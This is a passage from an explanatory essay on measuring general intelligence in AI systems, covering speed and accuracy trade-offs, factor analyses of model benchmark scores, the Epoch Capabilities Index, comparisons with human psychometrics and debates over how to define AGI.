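The answer is about 150 words long, which would take a person almost four minutes to type at 40 words a minute. The model is faster than that in all three rows. But a person can tell which of two numbers is larger in about a second, much faster than a model that reasons for two minutes. All three rows could describe the same model, with the same weights and knowledge.

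Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their total score, so a system that deliberates at length over something trivial loses points. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed on every task instead of treating it as a separate faculty. They agree that speed is partly cognitive, since a system solves a problem faster if it chooses a good strategy or quickly connects the problem with what it knows. They argue for measuring it on practical grounds. A self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it, and a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

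Burnell and colleagues' approach of recording the time for every task suits machines better than the AGI Score's. Under the AGI Score, a company could gain points by installing faster chips without improving the model. A very slow system would lose all 10 speed points and a few more on timed memory tasks, but could still get full marks for mathematics however long it took. Timing every task avoids both problems, provided the tester also reports the hardware and how much reasoning the model was allowed.

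### Trading time for accuracy

Longer reasoning often improves accuracy but costs more. In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 cost an average of about $72 per task, and GPT-5.5 cost $26. These are different models, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole difference.

Extra reasoning may not make up for misreading a picture. On ClockBench's earlier leaderboard, the "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, while the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length, scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 High, which reasons much more, scored 11.1%. The versions may differ in other ways, and extra reasoning does not always hurt, since GPT-5.4 High later took first place.

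When two systems are equally accurate, the value of speed depends on the task. Suppose both answer 90% of customers' questions correctly, but one takes a second to reply and the other takes 40 seconds. In a phone call with 12 exchanges, the customer waits 12 seconds in total with the fast system and eight minutes with the slow one. Many callers would hang up, so the slow system would be nearly useless for this job despite its accuracy.

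The same company also has 600 invoices to check overnight, and each system takes as long per invoice as it does per reply. If they start at 10 p.m., the fast system finishes at 10:10 p.m. and the slow one at 4:40 a.m. Nobody looks at the results until 8 a.m., so the extra speed doesn't help, and the company should use whichever system is cheaper. With 2,000 invoices, the slow system would need about 22 hours, but the company could run several copies at once. Extra copies wouldn't speed up the phone call, because each reply depends on what the customer has just said.

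Google's benchmark of 30 Android development tasks shows a similar choice between real systems. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, GPT-6 Astra solved 28.0% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol 29.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Astra took 7.9 hours to run the full set and cost about $376, while Sol took 26.6 hours and cost about $100. A developer waiting for each result might pay for Astra, which averaged 16 minutes per task instead of 53. A team that left the work running over a weekend could use Sol and save almost three-quarters of the cost.

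## Whether AI systems show the same structure of abilities as people

Memory, perception and reasoning are partly separate abilities in people, but in AI systems they might increase and decrease together, or abilities might divide in quite different ways. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out by applying factor analysis, the method behind most lists of human abilities, to the test results of AI models.

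### Models as test-takers

The analyst makes a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and treats the models like people who have all sat the same tests. The analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of a few abilities plus an error:

score = (loading 1 × ability 1) + (loading 2 × ability 2) + … + error

A benchmark's loadings are the same for every model, but the models' abilities differ. The analyst sees only the scores and has to estimate everything else from the correlations between them.

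Suppose the table has two maths benchmarks and two history benchmarks. If every pair correlates at about 0.6, a maths score predicts a history score as well as it predicts the other maths score, and one general factor is enough to explain the scores. If the correlation is 0.8 within each subject and near zero between subjects, there are two separate abilities. Correlations of 0.8 within subjects and 0.6 between them would suggest a general factor plus narrower ones, which is the usual pattern in people.

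Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if maths benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with history questions, there is little evidence that they measure mathematical ability in particular.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which would be odd if one ability explained performance on every task.

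The three factors fitted the data poorly, probably because 29 models are too few. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two successive versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average on reasoning. No other model scored above 1.1. The published scores imply that these two versions account for 78% of the variation in reasoning, so the factor may mostly reflect the difference between InstructGPT and the other models.

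*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, removed those that were too similar to each other, and analysed the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

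They had also predicted four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. A model with these four abilities failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The only narrower factor they found combined knowledge with reading.

This is weak evidence against the human divisions, because some tests matched their labels poorly. Ilić and Gignac counted HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with those on a test they had classified as reading, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with those on their other two fluid reasoning tests, both of which were arithmetic problems. The study also could not have found separate memory, spatial or speed abilities, because none of its 12 tests covered them.

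Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor is intelligence or achievement. Chollet draws much the same distinction between the ability to learn and skills already learned.

### Larger samples in 2026

Kearns's Oxford master's thesis covers 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

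| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor: 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Largest factor: 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Not given | One factor: 75% |

The newer studies support the earlier finding that a model which does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. They do not reproduce Burnell's three factors, but ten benchmarks are unlikely to reveal narrower factors, since detecting each one requires several similar tests. Both papers predate the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

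The result in Kearns's data also depends on how the scores are scaled. Near the top of a test, a small rise in the score can require a large gain in ability. On the S-shaped curve he uses, ignoring lucky guesses, going from 95% to 99% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 84%. When he rescaled the scores to allow for this, no single factor dominated any longer, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance.

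All three of these factors increase with model size, so the factors may still have something in common. As with the verbal and spatial factors in the worked example on human intelligence, statistical models with and without a general factor may fit the scores equally well.

### Model size and training compute

Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mainly a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters. A third quantity can easily make two others correlate. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but the correlation is much weaker among children of the same age.

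His own results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The dominant factor shares about 47% of its variance with parameter count. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Even the test most closely tied to size shared only 52% of its variance with size. If size were all that two such tests had in common, they would correlate at about 0.52, below the actual average of 0.64 for all the tests.

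Kearns uses the model that includes size to argue that the dominant factor is illusory, but rescaling the scores without including size had already split the factor in almost the same way.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, because training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, depends on the amount of training text as well. Some of the correlation that remained after Kearns removed the effect of model size may come from differences in compute.

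He describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues that deals with compute more directly. They reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They then assumed that within a model family, meaning versions of different sizes from one developer, each component follows a straight line:

capability = slope × log(compute) + starting point

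Within a model family, each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount, but that amount and the starting point differ between families. Capability estimates based on benchmark scores predicted performance on harder tasks better than compute or parameter count did, so the scores contain information beyond the size of the training run, such as how well the developer used the compute.

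Differences in training compute can also make scores correlate across benchmarks that are supposed to measure different things. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks presented as tests of AI safety correlate strongly with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

The general factor is real even though compute plays a role in it, because compute is a cause of ability and a factor with a known cause can still predict scores. But the role of compute makes a common factor weaker evidence of a common mechanism. More compute could improve a model's arithmetic and its knowledge of history through entirely separate changes to its weights, and the two scores would still rise together.

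### Related models counted as separate

Factor analysis normally treats test-takers as independent, but many models are closely related because developers often take an existing open model and train it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. A thousand fine-tuned versions of one model provide little independent information, and any quirks they share have a large effect on the result. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, or basic designs.

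Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models and got very similar results, so near-duplicates probably did not create their general factor. But they selected their 591 models partly by comparing names and parameter counts, and this comparison cannot identify models with different names that came from the same parent model.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They accounted for shared ancestry by treating the base model, the one a developer started from, as a common cause of the scores. They inferred a chain in which general problem-solving affects the ability to follow instructions, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. CHC theory instead places its broad abilities side by side. Six benchmarks are too few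 to establish a general structure, but the study shows that different assumptions can lead to a very different account of models' abilities.

Unrelated companies also copy each other's methods, train on much of the same public text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. If they all work on maths and coding in the same year, scores in both will rise together even if the two abilities have nothing in common. Companies may also withhold models that do badly in internal tests, so the released models are an unrepresentative sample.

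### Abilities that no benchmark covers

A set of benchmarks without memory tests cannot yield a memory factor. In a hypothetical example, five models take only a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark. None of the models can remember an instruction the next day, but neither benchmark tests this.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Next-day memory (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 0% |
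| C | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| D | 75% | 55% | 0% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 0% |

Maths and coding scores correlate at 0.9 across the five models, and a single component explains 95% of the variance in the two scores. All five models would fail at a job that depends on remembering the previous day's instructions, even though an analyst might conclude from these scores that the models have one general ability and that Model E has the most of it.

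Adding the memory test would not change the factor analysis, because every model would score zero and an ability produces a factor only if test-takers differ on it. The zeros would still be visible in the individual scores, which is a good reason to report a cognitive profile even when one factor explains nearly all the differences between models.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible example of an ability that the usual benchmarks miss. They gave up to ten models a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the figure that completes a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but with ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Scores on the same test correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, although only six models had both scores. Visual reasoning may be partly separate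 from whatever the standard benchmarks measure, but confirming this would require a much larger sample.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope s for each benchmark, using this formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

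A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The next table uses invented values, with a slope of 1.5 for both benchmarks.

| | Easier benchmark (D = 1) | Harder benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (C = 2) | 82% | 18% |
| Stronger model (C = 3) | 95% | 50% |

The formula is closely related to those psychologists use to compare people who have answered different questions. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. An old and a new model with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model was tested on some of the same benchmarks as each of them.

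The scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 150 is therefore not twice as capable as one that scores 75.

If the formula fits well, a model's results on some benchmarks predict its results on others well, and the index is useful for tracking progress after older benchmarks become too easy. A good fit does not show that the index tracks companies' revenue or that the models use a single ability. The index also contains no information about abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

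Two models can also have the same index but different strengths. Suppose the formula predicts that both will score 50% on a coding benchmark and 50% on a visual one. The first model might actually score 70% on coding and 30% on the visual benchmark, and the second might do the reverse. A company that needs software written should choose the first.

Such differences matter more when the models are close in overall capability. Suppose a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a sample of old and new models, and specific strengths and errors for the other 25%. A buyer compares only the leading models, whose spread on the general factor is a third as large. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the general part falls from 75 to about 8, while the specific part stays at 25. The general factor now accounts for only a quarter of the variance among these models. A single overall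 score is therefore better suited to describing progress over years than to choosing between the current leading models.

### Whether a test means the same for people and machines

Even if models and people had the same factors, their scores might not be comparable. Comparing them requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses the example of a dog to show how this can fail. The dog scores zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read, although dogs have some intelligence.

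Psychologists check for invariance in steps. The same tests should depend on the same abilities in both groups, the loadings should be equal, and so should the intercepts, meaning the scores that people and machines with the same baseline ability would get. Suppose an exam has these formulas:

- people: score = 20 + 8 × ability
- models: score = 44 + 8 × ability

The models get 24 extra points because their training data contained some of the questions. A score of 68 then corresponds to an ability of 6 in a person but only 3 in a model. The exam still ranks models correctly against one another, provided they all had the same advantage, but it makes every model look better than a person of equal ability.

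None of the factor analyses above included people, so they could not test for invariance. A proper test would need large samples of both people and models that had taken the same battery. Haznitrama and colleagues compared only 11 people with 10 models.

In one of their tests, the player opens boxes on a grid to find hidden tokens, without reopening boxes already known to be empty. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember where they had looked, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models received the full record every time, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest image version. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image, although the text contained no new information. The task therefore largely tested memory in people and picture interpretation in models.

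Models also generally did better on the text version of the pattern puzzles, whereas people did better on the image version. People averaged 81% with images in an earlier study, but only 43 to 44% when Haznitrama and colleagues tested small groups of nine on a text version. Across the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse in roughly the same conditions as people. The other eight models showed no such similarity, or tended to do relatively well where people did badly.

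The samples are small, and newer models may be more like people in this respect. But the results are a serious problem for Google DeepMind's plan to report a system's percentile among people for each ability. If a system scored at the 30th percentile on the box task because it misread the grid, its developer might try to improve its memory instead. Testers could avoid this by giving people and AI systems the task with and without a record of moves, and with and without images, before deciding which ability the score represents.

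## Whether dividing intelligence distorts it

Even if every score measured the ability it was meant to measure, a cognitive profile might leave out the most important part of intelligence. On one view, intelligence is the coordinated use of abilities to reach a goal. If so, a system could score high on every ability and still fail because it doesn't combine them, or score low on some and reach the goal in another way.

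Suppose an AI assistant has to book a restaurant for a team dinner. That morning it read an email mentioning that one of the guests, Ms Okafor, uses a wheelchair, and it remembers this when asked about her. When shown a photo of a restaurant on Mill Street, it points out three steps at the door and explains that a wheelchair user couldn't get in. But when its user tells it to book Friday's dinner, it books the Mill Street restaurant. The assistant would have got full marks on separate tests of memory, vision and reasoning. Claude Haiku failed in a similar way in the Turn Bench games, when it recognised that building its farm was a mistake but kept building.

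A blind lawyer who works with a screen reader is an example of the opposite. On the AGI Score, she would get zero for visual processing and lose more points on the visual parts of working memory and speed. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Her profile would correctly show that she can't see, but her total would be a poor guide to how well she practises law.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

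Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence without listing abilities. It summarizes what existing definitions have in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information and rewards in return. Under this definition, memory, planning and reasoning matter only because they help an agent succeed, and it might succeed using capacities that people don't have.

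Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents score higher if they prefer the simplest explanation of what they have observed.

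The next table applies the formula to three environments, with invented values for V and K.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Quick learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pressing the left button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reward for alternating left and right | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.30** | **0.04** |

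The chess program plays perfectly but ranks far behind because it can do little else. Legg and Hutter intended this result. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is impossible to compute in general. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running every shorter program to see what it produces, but some never stop, and there is no general method for identifying them. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in a random sample of environments instead. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) addresses this problem.

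K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter consider this a small problem because switching between reasonable languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But a change of only 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. In a language with a one-symbol command for chess, the chess program in the table could come first. Bennett (2025) points out in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that the right choice of language can make any agent optimal.

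Even if Υ were easy to calculate, it would not replace a profile, because a total doesn't show whether an agent that is bad at scheduling meetings forgets what people told it or misreads the calendar. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without one of the usual capacities, such as planning or learning from experience, would cope with fewer environments. Legg also co-wrote Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, so he presumably sees no conflict between defining intelligence by its results and testing its parts.

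Legg and Hutter make a stronger argument against giving machines test batteries designed for people. A computer program could be just a collection of methods for answering IQ questions, and it might get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else. Psychologists can assume that this is not true of a person who takes the test. Each score in a profile of ten could have the same flaw. Private tasks in varied formats, which DeepMind recommends, reduce this risk but do not remove it.

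### Abilities that share processes or help each other grow

Some psychologists explain *g* without assuming that people have a general ability. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, every test draws on processes specific to its subject, such as recognising words or rotating shapes, and on executive processes that most tests require, such as keeping attention on the task and holding back a wrong response. Scores on different tests correlate because the tests share executive processes. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* is then a composite of several abilities rather than a psychological attribute in its own right.

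*How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap* describes the shared processes as a bottleneck that limits performance on many tasks. Suppose a person solves a problem only if both a shared step and a specialised step go right. The shared step goes right 50% of the time, and the specialised steps for verbal and spatial problems each go right 95% of the time. The person would score about 48% on both tests, and their profile would show verbal and spatial weaknesses even though only the shared step is weak. If this theory is correct, no test isolates one ability, several low scores can have a single cause, and adding up the scores counts that cause several times.

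An experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* supports the theory. People solved pattern puzzles while the researchers put an extra load on one part of their working memory at a time. Scores fell when the load was on the central executive, which controls attention, but not when it was on the short-term stores for sounds or images.

Other evidence is less clear. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed tests of holding back responses, switching between tasks and clearing old information from working memory. The general factors that were moderately related to fluid intelligence reflected how fast people worked. Speed may therefore explain some of the overlap that process-overlap theory attributes to executive control.

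*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a different explanation, the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, in which abilities help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The equations come from ecology, where they describe how populations affect each other's growth. For two abilities that have finished growing, they simplify to:

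- vocabulary = vocabulary limit + m × reasoning
- reasoning = reasoning limit + m × vocabulary

Each ability's limit is the level it would reach without help from the other, and m is the strength of that help. The example below uses invented limits and sets m to one third.

| | Vocabulary limit | Reasoning limit | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 80 | 40 | 105 | 75 |
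| Person B | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Person A ends up better at reasoning than Person B, although both had the same limit for it. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across a population, the final abilities correlate at 0.6. That is about the average correlation between the broad abilities in CHC theory, and here it arises without a common cause.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at pattern reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than one based on *g*. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern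 in 227 children aged 6 to 8 (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, 2019). Both studies covered only these two abilities, and neither experimentally changed one to see whether the other would change too.

In the mutualism model, a reasoning test can measure how well someone reasons today, but not how much their vocabulary helped them develop that ability. An early weakness in one ability also holds back the others. If abilities help each other in a similar way during an AI model's training, adding a memory to the finished model might bring smaller gains than training it with one from the start, but the human studies can't establish this.

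These theories are arguments against a single general ability, but they don't show that dividing intelligence is a mistake. Process overlap theory requires distinct processes that tests share, and mutualism requires separate abilities that can affect each other. But both theories undermine the assumption that each score reflects one process.

Neither AI framework depends on that assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the ten abilities in their framework depend heavily on one another and that many of their tests measure several at once. Understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and even recognising an object takes some general knowledge.

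Burnell and colleagues cite Kovacs and Conway for the point that basic faculties "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another". They added problem solving and social cognition to their list partly to test how well a system combines the other eight. They say that to solve a problem, a system has to understand it, find the relevant knowledge, break the problem into smaller goals, and plan and carry out a series of actions. The assistant that booked Mill Street would fail a test like this even with perfect scores for memory, vision and reasoning.

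### Differences between people and parts of a system

Most of the evidence for CHC theory comes from differences between people, and a pattern found across people can be reversed within any one person. The following figures for three typists are invented to illustrate this.

| Typist | Normal speed (words a minute) | Errors per 100 words | Hurried speed (words a minute) | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
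| Beginner | 40 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 60 | 4 | 70 | 6 |
| Expert | 80 | 2 | 90 | 4 |

Faster typists make fewer errors, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But each typist makes more errors when hurrying. A manager who only compared typists with each other might tell everyone to type faster, which would lead to more errors.

People with high processing speed, who are quick at simple tasks, also tend to reason well. But a language model set to reason for longer is slower and often more accurate. A positive correlation between two abilities across people therefore doesn't show how they affect each other within one person, and it is even weaker evidence of how they affect each other in a machine.

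*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) applies the usual criticism of *g*, that correlations alone can't show what causes them, to researchers who look for a *g* in AI systems. The paper suggests that they could answer it by treating *g* as a summary of the correlations and not as a cause of anything.

The criticism is correct, but researchers can get other evidence by changing one thing in a single person or system and seeing what else changes. They have done this by loading one part of working memory at a time, and Henry Molaison's surgeon did it unintentionally.

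Testing whether two abilities are separate is much easier with a machine than with a person, because a tester can clear the machine's memory or change its input and then run the same task again. For example, GPT-5 did far better on the hidden-token task once it had a text description of the grid, so its main problem was reading the picture. Correlations across models could not have shown this about GPT-5. Long-term storage also passes this kind of test as a separate ability, because both people and machines can lose it and still do well on an exam. The other abilities on the list each need their own evidence.

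### A human list for a different kind of mind

A system that scored 100% on the AGI Score would have the abilities of a highly proficient adult, but a generally intelligent system might not score 100%. Suppose four programs, each useless alone, exchange messages and together do scientific research as well as a person. Testers who examined one program at a time, or who treated the messages as an outside tool and blocked them, would give the system a very low score because they would be testing whether it is organised like a person.

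The AGI Score has a milder form of this problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues have no clear rule for which workarounds to allow. They let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which lets a model use its skill with language to make up for what it can't work out in one step. But they call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses its long context window to make up for a weak memory.

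Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that their list doesn't cover. Some AI systems already perceive distances with laser sensors and produce images directly, which no person can do. Language models also take in text without seeing it. Their list includes this as a separate kind of perception, although people have no equivalent.

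Bennett proposes a definition of intelligence that doesn't start from a list of abilities. In his view, it makes no sense to call software intelligent on its own, because its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the environment, which determines what counts as success. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much performance can change when only the harness changes.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) builds on the computer scientist Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation, and quotes his condition that the system must adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter had rejected the part about resources. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

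Bennett considers system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, plus others. He takes AGI to mean an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to choose which questions to pursue, plan useful experiments and carry them out.

This avoids dividing the system into parts, but it often can't rank two systems. If only one can write software and only the other can cook, neither can complete all of the other's tasks. Bennett also has to list what an artificial scientist needs, including autonomy, motives, learning about cause and effect, and balancing the search for new knowledge with the use of what it already knows. These are again separate abilities, and a developer whose artificial scientist kept running useless experiments would want to test each of them. Bennett's standard also still compares the system with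 a human scientist.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, so a list of human abilities is the obvious place to start. The list is much less suitable for measuring intelligence in general, since a low score may only mean that a system works differently from a person. Their decision to leave out physical skills is also partly a judgement about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that valuing mental abilities above physical ones is always a choice about values, even in definitions that look purely technical.

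### The exchange in *Nature*

In early 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current AI systems have general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They argue that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour alone and should judge machines the same way.

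They also think critics demand more of machines than of people. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, so they argue that a machine doesn't need a body to be intelligent. They say it doesn't need its own goals either, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked. Slow learning doesn't matter to them, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Chollet would disagree with the last point, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

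In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what people can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred. Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, argued that a table with a reply to every possible input would behave intelligently without being intelligent, though he accepted that it might have to be larger than the visible universe. He concluded that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, and that it is reasonable to consider what produced the behaviour.

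In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that high benchmark scores don't demonstrate this. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar answers. In one study they cite, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

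They rely partly on Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter wrote that they did not care whether a system looks intelligent on the inside. The news study is better support, and it doesn't require looking inside a system, because overconfidence is visible in behaviour and a test of metacognition could measure it. Gary Marcus is also a co-author of the AGI Score, which measures what systems do.

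The two sides disagree mainly about what behaviour is enough for a system to count as AGI. Chen and his co-authors accept good performance on a wide range of tasks, and they point out that people are unreliable too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also require reliability in new situations. More testing could show how reliable a system is, but it wouldn't settle how reliable the system must be to qualify.

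### Telling a failure of integration from a missing ability

Testers can check whether a system lacks an ability or fails to combine the ones it has. Suppose booking the dinner takes four steps: remembering the guests' needs, reading the photos, working out which restaurants are suitable and making the reservation. A tester gives the assistant each step separately, using the same set of bookings, and it gets each step right 95% of the time.

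If errors on different steps are independent, the assistant should complete about 81% of the bookings (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In the worst case, each failed booking has only one error, so 20% fail and the assistant should still complete 80%. If it completes only 40%, the error rates measured on separate steps can't explain the result. Either some steps go wrong only when combined with others, or the job needs something the tester didn't measure.

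The tester can then repeat the failed bookings with one kind of help at a time.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The assistant fails a step even when it is tested alone, in several formats and with plenty of time | It lacks the ability |
| It completes the booking when the tester supplies the correct result of one step | It can do that step alone but not during the larger task |
| It completes the booking after a reminder to check that every guest can get in | It has the knowledge but doesn't use it unprompted |
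| It fails a step alone but completes the booking anyway | It has found another route |

A reminder may give away part of the solution, so the tester should also try a neutral one, such as "check your work". If the assistant has found another way to do the task, the tester should check how reliable it is. For example, an assistant that reads restaurants' written access notes instead of looking at their photos will fail whenever a restaurant hasn't written any.

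A defender of cognitive profiles could reply that using knowledge unprompted is just another ability to add to the list. DeepMind's list already has something close to it. Its executive functions include keeping a goal in mind, and its memory tests include remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk while at the shop. Some failures of integration therefore come from lacking an ability that the tester had not thought to measure.

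Ten faculties can combine in 1,013 ways, from pairs up to all ten together, which is too many for any list to cover. A system might handle one combination well and another badly. Two composite faculties cover only a few of these combinations, so a company that depends on a particular one has to test it directly.

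## How a benchmark score can rise without an equal gain in usefulness

Many employers give applicants a short test of reasoning and knowledge instead of testing every combination of abilities that a job needs, because scores on such tests predict job performance to some extent. Psychologists call the degree to which a test's scores predict a later outcome the test's predictive validity. The benchmark scores of AI systems are harder to use to predict job performance.

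### What test scores predict about people

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring and estimated the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. The uncorrected figure was 0.28. They raised it because supervisors make errors when rating performance, and because researchers can usually follow only the applicants who were hired. Ability varies less among those hired than among all applicants, which lowers the correlation.

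Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for the fact that studies include only people who were hired. Many studies tested existing employees who hadn't been selected by that test, so there was little to correct. They estimated the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.31. According to SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests do. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and rejects the claim that the true correlation is much lower than earlier estimates.

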